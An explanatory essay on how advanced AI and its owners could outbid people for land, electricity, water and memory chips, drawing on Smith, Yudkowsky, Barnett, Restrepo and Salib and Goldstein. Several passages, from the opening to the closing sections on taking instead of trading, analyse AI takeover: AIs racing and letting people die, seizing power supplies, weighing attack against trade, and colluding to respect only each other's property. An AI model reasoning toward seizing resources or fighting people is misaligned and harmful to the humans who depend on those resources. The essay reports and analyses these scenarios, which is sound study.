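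An AI could move its industry into space early and finish its growth there, but that would take some care and time, and Christiano suspects an AI in a hurry would not bother. He finds it much more plausible that rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate as a by-product than that a Dyson sphere would block the sunlight.

Even a short delay matters when AIs are competing. A single AI with no competitors would lose less than a billionth of its eventual resources by waiting a month. But if two AIs' industries double every year and one starts a month late to protect people, the other's will be 6% larger from then on. That might decide a war or a race to claim asteroids. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason people would die after a takeover, because to win, each AI may need to grow fast or seize what people have. An AI that cared a little about people might still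 not risk losing to protect them.

If construction around the Sun began, the light on Earth would change very little at first. *Eternity in Six Hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes machines that take Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors, using the energy from each batch to make the next. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the job would take 31 years, with most of the material moved in the last four.

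When construction uses its own output to expand, most of the growth comes near the end. Suppose solar collectors are spread evenly over a sphere between the Earth and the Sun, and their area doubles every year. Ten years before they cover the whole sphere, they block 0.1% of the sunlight, which few people would notice without instruments. They block 3% five years before completion and half one year before. By the time farmers saw their harvests shrink, the builders would control far more energy than everyone on Earth.

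Soares expects the Earth to freeze at this point, but that depends on what happens to the energy the collectors absorb. They would have to re-emit most of it as infrared radiation, and some of this would still warm the Earth unless they directed it elsewhere. But plants cannot grow on infrared, so crops would fail whether or not the oceans froze. Collectors beyond the Earth's orbit would not block its sunlight, but their waste heat could warm the planet.

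### Data centres in orbit

Companies have begun planning to move computers off the Earth. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a chip used in data centres. That month Google announced Project Suncatcher, which aims to put its own AI chips in orbit, beginning with two prototype satellites in early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites to serve as data centres. SpaceX described them in its application as a first step towards a civilisation that can harness the Sun's full power.

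A solar panel in a suitable orbit is in sunlight almost all the time, and Google says it can produce up to eight times as much energy as one on the ground. It also takes up no farmland. Computers in orbit send nearly all their heat into space, so adding more of them there would largely avoid the warming shown in the table above.

Cooling the satellite is difficult, however, because there is no air or water to carry the heat away. A flat radiator at 27 °C sheds about 920 watts per square metre from its two sides combined, minus the heat it absorbs from the Sun and the Earth. A data centre in orbit that used 5 gigawatts, the power planned for Meta's Louisiana campus, would need more than five square kilometres of radiator.

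Launching all this is expensive. Google estimates that running a data centre in orbit could cost about as much as powering one on the ground if launch prices fell below $200 a kilogram, which it thinks possible by the mid-2030s. SpaceX has said that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year would add 100 gigawatts of computing capacity each time, nearly twice the average power use of all the world's data centres in 2025. That is far more than all the world's rockets now lift in a year. The chips, panels and rockets would still come from factories on Earth, so moving into orbit would relieve the demand for land and electricity sooner than the demand for metals and chips.

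Companies are considering putting computers in orbit despite the expense, which suggests they expect land, power and permits on the ground to become harder to get. If orbital computing works, it will limit what they are willing to pay for land or power on Earth, because above some price they would launch their computers instead. That limit may still be more than many people can afford. If electricity in orbit cost 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, for instance, AI's owners might bid up to about that much for electricity on the ground. If all energy were sold at that price, the amount the average person now uses would cost about $2,000 a year, more than many of the world's poorest people have to live on.

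## How AI bids against people for land, power and materials

While operating in orbit remains expensive, AI's owners will buy most of what they need on Earth, in the same markets as everyone else. Suppose a valley has ten equal fields and ten tenant farmers who differ in skill. The best farmer could afford a rent of $1,000 a year, the next best $900, and so on down to $100. Then an AI company arrives that could profitably pay $100,000 a year for any field.

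If the company wants one field, it has to outbid only the farmer with the lowest bid, so the rent settles a little above $100. If it wants five, the rent has to rise above $500 before enough farmers drop out. Even all ten fields would cost it only a little over $1,000 each. If a second AI company bids against it, the rent climbs towards $100,000.

Farmers who stay also pay the higher rent, because a landlord who can get $500 from an AI company will not accept $100 from a farmer. How far the rent rises depends mainly on how many fields AI companies want. Their budgets matter once they want more fields than there are.

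Electricity and memory chips sell in much the same way as land, except that high prices encourage investors to build more power stations and factories, while the supply of land is largely fixed.

### One hectare, three uses

A hectare of good corn land in the American Midwest yields about 11 tonnes a year, which sells for roughly $1,900. A farmer pays around $600 a year to rent that hectare, while solar developers commonly offer about $2,500. Their panels would generate about 1,000 megawatt-hours a year, worth $40,000 at a wholesale price of $40 per megawatt-hour, and most of that money would pay for the panels.

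If a chip rents for $2 an hour and draws 1.6 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, it earns $1.25 per kilowatt-hour. Covered in solar panels, with batteries for the night, the same hectare could power enough chips to bring in $1.25 million a year.

| Use of the hectare | Yearly sales | Yearly rent for the landowner |
|---|---|---|
| Corn | $1,900 | $600 |
| Solar power for the grid | $40,000 | $2,500 |
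| Solar power for AI | $1,250,000 | At most $100,000, if other costs take 92% of sales |

The last rent is the most the company could offer the landowner. Chips, buildings, panels and staff use up most of its revenue, and the rent must come from what remains. If 8% of sales remains, the company could pay $100,000 and break even. It would pay that much only if it could not get the same electricity for less elsewhere.

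A hectare that holds the servers themselves brings in far more. Meta's campus in Louisiana will have 5 gigawatts of equipment on about 1,480 hectares. If it ran at full load and earned $1.25 per kilowatt-hour, each hectare would bring in $37 million a year, so the price of the land hardly affects whether the project makes money.

More efficient chips can increase how much an AI company can afford to pay for electricity. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If the price of a task falls more slowly than that, each kilowatt-hour brings in more revenue than before.

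### What such a rent would do to food

One hectare of cropland feeds about five people on average worldwide. If a farmer had to pay $100,000 a year to keep that hectare and passed the cost on, each of those people would pay an extra $20,000 a year for food, compared with the roughly $1,560 a year that a healthy diet cost in 2025.

People would economise by eating less meat, since animals eat much of what farmers grow. The 11 tonnes of corn from a Midwestern hectare contain enough energy to keep about 50 people alive. Even if 50 people split the rent and ate nothing but corn, each would pay an extra $2,000 a year. Someone living on $3 a day would need almost two years to earn that much.

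Farmers could also grow crops in greenhouses or stacked indoor farms, which need less land. But indoor farms that replace sunlight with lamps use a lot of electricity, and AI's owners would be bidding for that too.

### Why farm rents are nowhere near this

Grain can be shipped in from elsewhere, so one very expensive field does not raise the price of bread. Food prices would rise sharply only if AI's owners wanted so much land that farmers in most places had to match their bids.

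Solar farms covering 485,000 hectares, an area equal to 0.03% of the world's cropland, could generate all the electricity that data centres used in 2025. Data centres would need a tenth of the world's cropland for solar panels if they used about 330 times as much electricity as they do now, which is more than five times what the whole world uses. At the growth rate the IEA projects to 2030, they would reach that level in about four decades. The IEA reports that AI-focused data centres increased their electricity use by 50% in 2025. If all data centres grew at that rate, it would take about 14 years.

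AI companies would have little reason to take cropland first. Solar panels and servers don't need soil or rain, and a fibre cable can carry an AI's answers out of a desert. The Sahara covers about 920 million hectares. If each hectare produced 1,000 megawatt-hours of solar power a year, the total could be about 32 times the electricity the world uses. As long as such land is available, a company will pay no more for a field in Iowa than it saves by not building in a desert, for instance on power lines and staff.

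A shortage of chips also limits bidding for land, because a company that cannot get more chips does not need more land. In Noahpinion, Smith cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Since energy prices have changed little over the long run, he infers that the obstacles to making more compute are mostly something other than energy.

When a product needs several inputs, whoever sells the scarcest can charge the most. Share prices fit this pattern. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) found that AI has not raised the value of energy companies in general, because its demand is too small relative to the sector. But the shares of companies that make gas turbines and electrical equipment, which are in short supply, have become more closely tied to AI.

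According to Epoch AI's essay, land would be among the scarcest inputs if chips and robots became easy to make in vast numbers. The machines' owners could then bid up land prices until food became expensive.

### Electricity

Data centres used 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025, based on the total of 28,600 terawatt-hours in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Their use grew by 17% that year. In April 2026 the IEA projected that it would roughly double to 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, about 3% of the world total. The agency's *World Energy Outlook* in November projected 1,000 terawatt-hours for 2030, according to Asianet Newsable.

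The projected growth is about 100 terawatt-hours a year. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* projects that renewable sources alone will add about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year through 2030. That leaves little to spare, because the IEA expects total electricity use to grow by about as much in 2026 and 2027.

If electricity supply falls short, data centres are well placed to outbid households. Electricity is a small part of their costs, according to the IEA, and most of the money goes on computing hardware, which earns nothing while idle. A price rise of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would take 8% of the revenue of a data centre that earns $1.25 per kilowatt-hour, but it would raise the bill of a household paying 15 cents by two-thirds.

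Whether data centres have already raised household bills is in dispute, partly because a new customer can raise or lower other customers' bills. Suppose a power company has fixed costs of $1 billion a year for its power stations and lines, and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year. It has to charge 10 cents a kilowatt-hour to cover those costs. A data centre then buys another 2.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If the existing equipment can meet the extra demand, the charge falls to 8 cents. If the company has to spend another $500 million a year on new equipment and spreads the cost over all its customers, the charge rises to 12 cents.

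In the United States, growth in electricity use seems to have been accompanied by lower prices more often than higher ones until 2024. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and The Brattle Group found that in the states where use grew most over five years, inflation-adjusted prices generally fell, by more than one cent per kilowatt-hour. Prices often rose in states where use shrank. Businesses gained more than households from the lower prices.

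That pattern could arise because data centres choose places where electricity is cheap. *Have data centers raised your electric bill* (2026), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), used statistical methods to allow for this and found that doubling data centre capacity cut residential prices by about 4% between 2015 and 2024. Power companies provide much of EPRI's funding and profit from selling to data centres, but the result agrees with the Berkeley and Brattle figures.

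The evidence on the other side comes mainly from PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states. PJM holds auctions to pay power stations for being available when demand peaks, and customers cover the cost through their bills. According to the IEA, the price reached the legal maximum in successive auctions, and PJM's independent monitor named expected demand from data centres as a key cause. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the consultancy E3, also attributes part of an earlier jump in PJM's auction prices to growing demand, primarily from data centres. E3 cites a Georgia Tech paper that found a small average rise in electricity rates in some US counties after their first data centre arrived.

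These findings are compatible. Most of the reassuring data come from years when many grids had spare capacity, and statewide averages can hide increases near clusters of data centres. The PJM auctions are based on forecasts of a much larger build-out. Those forecasts may be too high, because developers often apply for power at several sites and build at only one. If they are, households pay for power stations to serve data centres that never open.

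New investment can end this kind of shortage, but not quickly. A developer can build a data centre in one or two years, but major power lines usually take much longer. Traders in Texas seem to expect supply to keep up, since contracts for electricity delivered in 2030 cost about the same as those for 2027. The IEA calculates that existing grids could accommodate all the data centres expected by 2035 if these cut their demand for roughly 9 to 88 hours a year (0.1% to 1% of the time). Owners are reluctant to do so because idle chips cost them money.

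### Land

Data centre developers have offered several times what farmers pay for land near good power connections. *Farmer turns down $15.7 million offer from data center developers* (Ma, 2026) reports an offer of $60,000 an acre for 261 acres in Pennsylvania. The farmer turned it down and took $2 million from a trust that will keep the land in farming, according to AgWeb's *Land Rush*. Prices for some sites in the south-eastern United States have reached $250,000 to $1 million an acre, according to RFD-TV's *Data Centers Reshape Farmland Values Across the Southeast*. In northern Virginia, an investor paid $615 million for fewer than 100 acres that already had permission for data centres, according to TechSpot's *Farmers are rejecting massive offers as AI data centers hunt for land*.

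Ordinary farmland costs far less. Michigan farmland averaged $6,800 an acre in 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan farmland prices increasing at highest rate in country* (2026). Estes's *Texas Land Market Hits New Milestones as Prices Continue to Rise* (2026) gives $5,214 an acre for rural land in Texas. The right-hand column below shows how much the land must earn to return 4% on its purchase price.

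| Land | Price per acre | Yearly equivalent per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, rural average | $5,214 | $520 |
| Michigan, farmland average | $6,800 | $670 |
| Pennsylvania farm, refused offer | $60,000 | $5,900 |
| South-east, some data centre sites | $250,000 to $1 million | $25,000 to $99,000 |
| Northern Virginia, one sale | Over $6 million | Over $600,000 |

A few sites have therefore already reached the $100,000 rent of the food example without raising the price of bread. Buyers pay those prices mostly for power lines, permits and closeness to other data centres. Land prices in general have risen much more slowly. Michigan's 7.8% increase was the largest of any state, and an agricultural economist there said farmland had been a good investment for 25 years, since long before the AI boom.

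Data centres also account for little of the farmland that the United States loses. Housing, shops and other development were taking 1 to 1.5 million acres a year before the recent wave of data centres, according to Farm Futures' *Rural development and AI*. It would take about 270 new campuses the size of Meta's every year to use even 1 million acres.

Local effects can still be severe, and they depend on who owns the land. A farmer who sells may become rich, while a tenant has to leave. Neighbours who want to keep farming may face higher property taxes as land values rise. An Indiana farmer complained of this to Ambrook, blaming private equity firms that were buying land before data centre developers came. In Wisconsin, dairy farmers who want to expand or start out face prices of $23,000 an acre, according to AgWeb's *The Silicon Scramble*.

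Much of the premium for data centre land should be temporary, because a new power line can turn thousands of ordinary fields into possible sites. The total area of land is fixed, but data centres would have to grow several hundredfold before that constrained them.

### Water

The world withdraws about 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year, mostly for farming. Data centres consumed between 0.006% and 0.11% of that amount in 2025, based on the Rystad Energy and United Nations University estimates.

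Data centres' share of water use can be thousands of times larger locally than overall. In The Dalles, an Oregon city of about 16,000 people, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021, according to records the city released. RFD-TV reports that access to water increasingly affects land values in the south-eastern United States.

Data centres could outbid almost any other user for water. Rystad's estimate implies that they use just under half a litre of cooling water per kilowatt-hour. If a company had to buy desalinated seawater at $1 a cubic metre, that would add a twentieth of a cent to the cost of each kilowatt-hour, which brings in $1.25 of revenue. At the same price, a person using 100 litres a day would pay 10 cents a day. But irrigating a hectare of corn with 5,000 cubic metres would cost $5,000, more than twice what the crop is worth.

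Desalination can therefore protect coastal households, but not farmers, from a lasting water shortage at a price most households could afford. Inland, a company can cool its servers with sealed pipes and fans, which use less water but usually more electricity. Where data centres and farms draw on the same ancient groundwater, the loss may be effectively permanent, since some aquifers take thousands of years to refill.

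### Memory chips

Competition from AI has affected ordinary buyers most clearly in the market for memory chips. Phones, laptops and AI servers all need these chips, which the same factories make on silicon wafers. The market research firm IDC (2025) called this a zero-sum game because a wafer used for AI memory can't be used for a phone or laptop.

By December 2026, AI orders and long-term supply agreements accounted for about half of available memory capacity, according to an IDC forecast described in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). The table compares 2025 with IDC's forecast for 2027. The average phone price and the PC total for 2025 are calculated back from IDC's yearly changes.

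| | 2025 | 2027 (forecast) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones shipped | 1,270 million | 953 million | −25% |
| Smartphones under $200 | 533 million | 180 million | −66% |
| Average smartphone price | $455 | $682 | +50% |
| PCs shipped | 296 million | 227 million | −23% |

Shipments of phones above $200 would rise slightly, so the whole decline would be in cheaper phones. Memory accounts for a larger share of the cost of these phones, and the people who buy them are the least able to pay more.

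The average phone price goes up when cheap models disappear, even if no individual price changes, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). The 50% rise in the average therefore does not mean that each phone costs 50% more. If phones under $200 cost $130 on average, their smaller share of sales would by itself raise the average to about $585, accounting for more than half of the increase. However, some of those phones are still on sale at prices that have risen above $200.

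This shortage comes from a lack of factories, so investment can end it. IDC expects relief in the second half of 2028, although it thinks new capacity will probably go to AI and servers first. Its earlier forecasts were too optimistic. In February, IDC (2026) predicted that phone shipments would grow by 1.9% in 2027, but by December it expected them to fall by 12.6%. Counterpoint, another research firm, expects a recovery in 2028 that would still leave shipments 14% below their 2025 level, according to GeekRadar's *Why a 6% smartphone rebound would still leave shipments below 2025* (2026).

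Memory production has been growing, and in late 2025 IDC expected the supply of the two main types to increase by 16% and 17% in 2026. Phone makers are getting less because AI's demand is growing faster than supply. More investment can in principle end the shortage, but it could last for many years if demand keeps growing faster. The effects are milder than those of a food shortage, since people can keep their old phones longer or buy used ones.

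### Proposals to limit data centres

Data centres were a major issue in the US midterm elections of November 2026. That month, leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium on new AI data centres, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders favours a hard cap. Smith, in Noahpinion, would accept looser limits, such as laws that stop AI from using too much of the land and energy people need to live.

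States and cities have gone further than Congress. New York has a data center moratorium, and as of December a bill with strict rules was on its way to the governor (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*). A Virginia state senator has proposed halting new approvals for three years from July 2027 (Krishnan, 2026, *Virginia Democratic Senator Proposes Statewide 3-Year Data Center Moratorium*). In Washington state, the governor backs tighter regulation, while environmental justice groups want a moratorium (Sundberg, 2026, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*).

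*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centre construction. Some have settled for less than campaigners wanted, such as Memphis, which chose a short pause over a one-year moratorium, Building Design+Construction reported in November (*Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium*, 2026). Local governments also have reason to welcome data centres, which can bring in $20 million to more than $150 million a year in tax, according to AgWeb. Developers may respond to a pause in one county by building in another.

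Other governments charge data centres more. From January 2027, Virginia will put very large, steady users of electricity in a separate price class, with minimum charges and fees for leaving early. Quebec's public power company has proposed charging data centres about twice what other large customers pay, according to the IEA. Such charges can keep the cost of new power stations off household bills, but they may do little to reduce demand. If the price rose from 5 cents a kilowatt-hour to 10, a company earning $1.25 from each kilowatt-hour would still want nearly as much electricity as before. Singapore has at times limited new connections for data centres, which restricts their electricity use however much they are willing to pay.

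## What comparative advantage does and does not guarantee

Noah Smith has argued in Noahpinion since 2024 that limits on data centres could also protect wages. He relies on comparative advantage, which economists use to explain why a country gains by trading with another that is better at making everything. A producer has a comparative advantage in a product if its opportunity cost is lower, meaning that it gives up less than others do to make it. If this also holds between people and advanced AI, people could keep earning wages, and bidding for food and power, after machines had surpassed them at every kind of work.

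### Two countries

The economist David Ricardo set out the principle of comparative advantage in 1817. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two made-up countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

| | Time for 10 hotdogs | Time for 15 buns | Total work without trade | Total work with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

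When Sylvania and Freedonia trade, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs and no buns, while Freedonia makes 15 hotdogs and 60 buns. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 hotdogs. Each country ends up with the 30 hotdogs and 30 buns it wanted and does less work than it would without trade, even though Freedonia is faster at making both products.

In the time it takes to make one hotdog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5. Sylvania therefore gives up fewer buns for each hotdog it makes. Both countries gain from trading at any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog, and here the rate is 2.

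The price also determines how wages compare. In an hour, a Sylvanian earns one hotdog, which is worth 2 buns, while a Freedonian can make 3.75 buns. Sylvanians therefore earn 53% as much as Freedonians. If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at making both products, Sylvanians would earn about 1/2,000 as much as Freedonians, but an hour's work would still buy them at least 1.5 buns.

### An AI with better things to do

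In Smith's example, a certain amount of compute can do $1,000 worth of work as a doctor in an hour-long appointment, while a human doctor can do $200 worth. The same compute could do $2,000 worth of work as an electrical engineer. Its owner would earn less by using it to see patients, so the human doctor keeps the job despite producing a fifth as much value in it.

Comparative advantage keeps people employed only if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people in the same way. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one because the investor's own time is limited. An AI can copy itself, so time does not limit it like this. Smith suggests that compute limits AI instead, because the world has a finite amount of it at any moment and people can work without it.

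Some readers objected that compute would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replied that more AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI, so its opportunity cost keeps rising. But the price of compute depends on the least valuable job it is used for, not the most valuable. Once there is enough compute for all the $2,000 engineering jobs, its owners will rent out the rest for whatever the next most valuable job pays.

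The table shows the most a human doctor could charge as that happens.

| What the compute could earn elsewhere | Top fee if five human appointments are as good as one with the AI | Top fee if the patient wants only one appointment |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $900 | $180 | $100 |
| $800 | $160 | Nothing |
| $50 | $10 | Nothing |

The right-hand column falls faster because the patient gets $800 more benefit from the AI, so a human doctor has to be at least $800 cheaper to compete. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith's post, similarly argues that few people would choose a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate. The reply adds that an AI could finish many jobs in less time than it takes to explain them to a person. One reader answered that AI would be too expensive for such jobs because it would be busy with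 more valuable ones. That is true in the top row of the table but not in the bottom one.

People may also struggle to keep up with the changes. Smith imagines that AI takes over medicine and the medical schools close, but a decade later compute becomes so valuable for other uses that people are needed as doctors again.

### How much compute a worker saves

Whether compute would stay expensive is hard to predict, because two familiar economic patterns suggest opposite answers. When more workers arrive, they eventually find useful things to do, and labour keeps its value. When demand for a manufactured product grows, companies build more factories, and the product usually gets cheaper. *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* points out that advanced AI would be both a worker and a manufactured product. Its price would depend on whether new uses for AI appeared faster than new chips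 and robots.

The same essay includes a guess that an AI able to replace a person would cost well under $0.10 an hour to run. A person competing with it at that price would earn less than $1 for a ten-hour day, while a healthy diet costs $4.28 a day.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which compute keeps growing and can eventually do any task. In his model, wages settle at or below the value of the compute needed to do the same work. If replacing someone would take ten chips that each rent for $2 an hour, that person can earn up to $20 an hour.

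Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^16 to 10^18 calculations per second. A leading AI chip performs roughly 10^15, so matching a brain would take 10 to 1,000 chips and cost $20 to $2,000 an hour. The low end of that range is 200 times the essay's guess of ten cents. The wage that comparative advantage would support depends heavily on how efficiently future AI will use its chips, which nobody knows.

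In Restrepo's model, no essential job stays exclusive to people. If only people grew food, for example, the economy would soon have far more of everything else, and food would become so valuable that the owners of compute would use it to grow food too. People could still farm, but the cost of using machines instead would limit their pay. Average wages end up higher than before advanced AI, while labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero. The model has no fixed supply of land, and including one could change the result for wages.

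Moving around and handling objects is often harder for computers than doing mathematics, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) finds that people could keep physical jobs for a long time if machines need a lot of compute to do them, and for good if machines never learn to do them or if compute stops growing. Advanced AI, by definition, can do these jobs. Compute might stop growing, but if that happens because land or energy has run out, people will be short of those too.

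*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) finds that a person could earn more than an AI that far outperforms them in every field, if the person is sufficiently better at coordinating the work of others. In one example, AI becomes steadily more competent but no better at coordinating. The human coordinators keep their jobs and start to manage teams of AIs, while other productive workers lose theirs. Wages fall for both groups. An AI that was also good at coordinating would compete for the remaining jobs.

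### Why energy is different

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible and is better than people at everything, including maintaining its own servers. If it is short of chips, it still benefits from hiring people to maintain the servers, because this frees its chips to search for primes. It can pay them with things it has plenty of, such as energy or the formula for a vaccine. In this example, the AI is short of chips, which people do not need to live, but has plenty of energy, which they do need.

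If the AI is short of energy instead, hiring people makes no sense. By assumption, the AI uses less energy than a person to do the same job, so paying a worker enough energy to live on would leave the AI less energy for finding primes. Salib and Goldstein conclude that the AI would then have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and let people starve.

The world has 0.19 hectares of cropland per person. Covered in solar panels, that land could run about 14 of today's AI chips around the clock. This hardly matters while chips are scarce, because there are none to spare for the land. If chips became plentiful, a worker who had to rent that land to grow food would need to produce more value than the 14 chips could, after subtracting the cost of the equipment. Matching the chips would become harder as AI improved.

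So far, shortages of chips, turbines and grid connections have limited AI more than the total supply of energy has. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI could end an energy shortage by developing fusion, after which chips would be the limit again. This would help for a time, but if people capped energy use to keep waste heat from warming the Earth, they and AI would again compete for a fixed supply.

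When Smith reposted his essay in 2026, he added a note saying that many readers had mistaken his conditional argument for a promise. He gave two examples of limits that would apply only to AI: a shortage of compute, and restrictions on the land and energy that data centres may use. He said that both amount to restricting data centres. This is why he worries more about AI taking land and energy than about lost jobs.

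A legal limit could therefore have the same effect as a natural one. If a government capped data centres' electricity use, compute would stay scarce, and its owners would save it for the most valuable work. In the doctor example, this would keep the price of compute near the top of the table. The cap would also keep farmland and power available for people. But compute would become more valuable to its existing owners, who would have more to gain from getting the cap lifted.

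*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* responds that once Smith relies on governments to stop AI from using too much energy, the argument is about politics rather than economics. That is correct, and it means comparative advantage cannot reassure anyone who doubts that governments would act. Smith's argument may still hold, since governments already decide who may use rivers and radio frequencies.

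### Why work might not pay enough

In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett accepts that people would always have a comparative advantage in something, but objects that this does not determine whether they could live on the pay. Anyone can find work by accepting a low enough wage. Comparative advantage shows which tasks people should do to maximize total output, but their wages could still be too low to buy food.

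Suppose a Sylvanian needs 30 hotdogs and 30 buns a week to stay alive and can work at most 40 hours. Working alone, the Sylvanian would get 24 of each. Trading with Freedonia would raise this to nearly 27, which is still not enough to survive.

Sylvania as a whole is never worse off with trade than without it, because it can always go back to making its own hotdogs and buns. Barnett's objection leaves out this valuable protection. If people kept enough farmland, tools and energy, they could still grow food and provide services for one another, whatever AI did.

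But Sylvania owns its fields and kitchens, and many workers own neither. If Sylvanians rented their fields and the landlord could get more from an AI company, they would have to pay the higher rent to go back to farming. The country's total income might rise while its tenants went hungry. Comparative advantage therefore protects people who own what they need to support themselves much better than people who have only their labour to sell.

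Yudkowsky objects that the arithmetic assumes both sides' labour will go on existing. In the example, Sylvania still has its workers at the end, whatever they earn. The theorem does not guarantee that employing someone will be worth the cost of keeping them alive, and it did not protect horses after cars arrived.

Yudkowsky also doubts that people could pay for the sunlight they use. He compares this to trying to get the $77 from Arnault by selling him a cookie. Even if Arnault valued a cookie at more than $77, he would not pay that much if he could buy one for less elsewhere. People would likewise have to offer an AI something it could not get more cheaply from another AI. This objection is strong if AI can use the sunlight to make more of itself, but weaker while a shortage of chips keeps it from using that sunlight.

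### Tabarrok's defence of human labour

The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok argues that human labour would keep its value alongside advanced AI, partly because workers have faced similar competition before. Over the past three centuries, population growth and better transport and communications have brought the average worker into competition with many millions of more capable people, yet the wages of less skilled workers have risen. Less skilled workers still found work because a skilled person who takes a factory job has to give up one that pays more.

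The comparison is useful, but those skilled people were expensive to produce. Each took about 20 years to raise, needed food and housing, and could do only one job at a time. If factories could produce equally skilled AI in large numbers, it would soon fill the best jobs and then start filling the others. Tabarrok later said that wages had risen mainly because of better technology and more capital rather than comparative advantage. Technology and capital could also grow quickly with advanced AI.

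Tabarrok also argues that AI is not a perfect substitute for people. If one AI can replace ten programmers but only two economists, people should become economists and leave programming to AI. More AI would then let everyone specialise, so each person could produce more.

Comparative advantage shows which job people should choose, but their pay still depends on the price of AI. If an AI that does the work of two economists costs ten cents an hour, nobody who can hire it will pay a human economist more than five cents an hour. Tabarrok accepts that the price of what people make could fall by more than their output rises, and that high wages are likely but not certain.

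Tabarrok also hopes that the people who own AI will spend their new wealth on things that other people provide. Some customers may prefer a human waiter or musician, which Barnett also gives as a reason wages might hold up. *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* responds in its comment section that such jobs cannot support people as a group. If people sell only to one another and buy their goods from AI, their money gradually runs out. The musician needs customers with income from somewhere else, such as shares or government payments.

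### Taking instead of trading

The theorem compares trading only with not trading, so it does not rule out that one side could do better by taking what the other has. In Yudkowsky's example, trade saves Freedonia one hour of work. If seizing Sylvania's fields would save it ten hours, and the fight would take fewer than nine, Freedonia would gain more by seizing them. Yudkowsky notes that Europeans took Native Americans' land instead of leaving it to them and trading, since the land could be worth more than their labour.

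Salib and Goldstein use made-up numbers to weigh the losses from fighting against the gains. If people and an AI leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so each has a reason to attack even though both would be better off at peace.

If the two sides can trade, and each exchange is worth 3 to both, then after 1,667 exchanges each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Today an AI's owner can take whatever the AI earns or shut it down, so the AI has little to lose by fighting.

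The result depends on how much the two sides care about the future. Salib and Goldstein leave this out and say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. But if each exchange counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking is still better. Trade is better only if the reduction is below 0.06% per exchange, which is equivalent to discounting the future by about 20% a year if the two sides trade daily, or less than 1% a year if they trade monthly.

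Each side must also expect the other to keep the peace. If a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000, trading is the better choice only if the chance that the other side will also trade is above 50%. Laws and a record of honoured contracts could raise each side's confidence in the other. Salib and Goldstein cite a 1999 review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as linked it with conflict. Those studies were about people, so their findings may not apply to AIs, which can copy themselves and do not need food.

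Trade also has to remain valuable to the AI. People could sell land and other resources at first, but after that they would have only their labour to offer. Salib and Goldstein accept that if this labour lost its value, an AI would again do better by seizing what was left. Their case for peace therefore depends on the same condition as Smith's case for wages, which is that AI faces a limit that people do not.

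Barnett is pessimistic about wages, but he thinks AI systems would usually prefer compromise to war. An attempt to take over could fail, and the more accomplices it needed, the more likely someone would be to expose it. AI systems would also have to deal with one another, and property law would let them do so without constantly guarding what they own. If some of them seized people's land, the others might fear losing theirs next.

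This last protection would disappear if AI systems could agree to respect one another's property but not people's. European settlers in America had courts and land titles for themselves while they took land from Native Americans.

### How the balance of power changes the bargain

Even when both sides prefer a deal to a war, the deal may be a poor one for people. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has a 50% chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both would do better with any deal that gives each of them more than that. The first row below shows this case, and the other rows use different odds or levels of damage.

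| AI's chance of winning | Resources a war would destroy | What the AI expects from war | What people could get in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40% to 60% |
| 99% | 20% | 79% | 1% to 21% |
| 99% | 1% | 98% | 1% to 2% |

Crops alone now cover about 12% of the world's land. With 2% of the land, people could feed eight billion only if most of it was excellent soil and they ate little but grain. An AI could therefore prefer a deal to war and still offer people too little to live as they do now.

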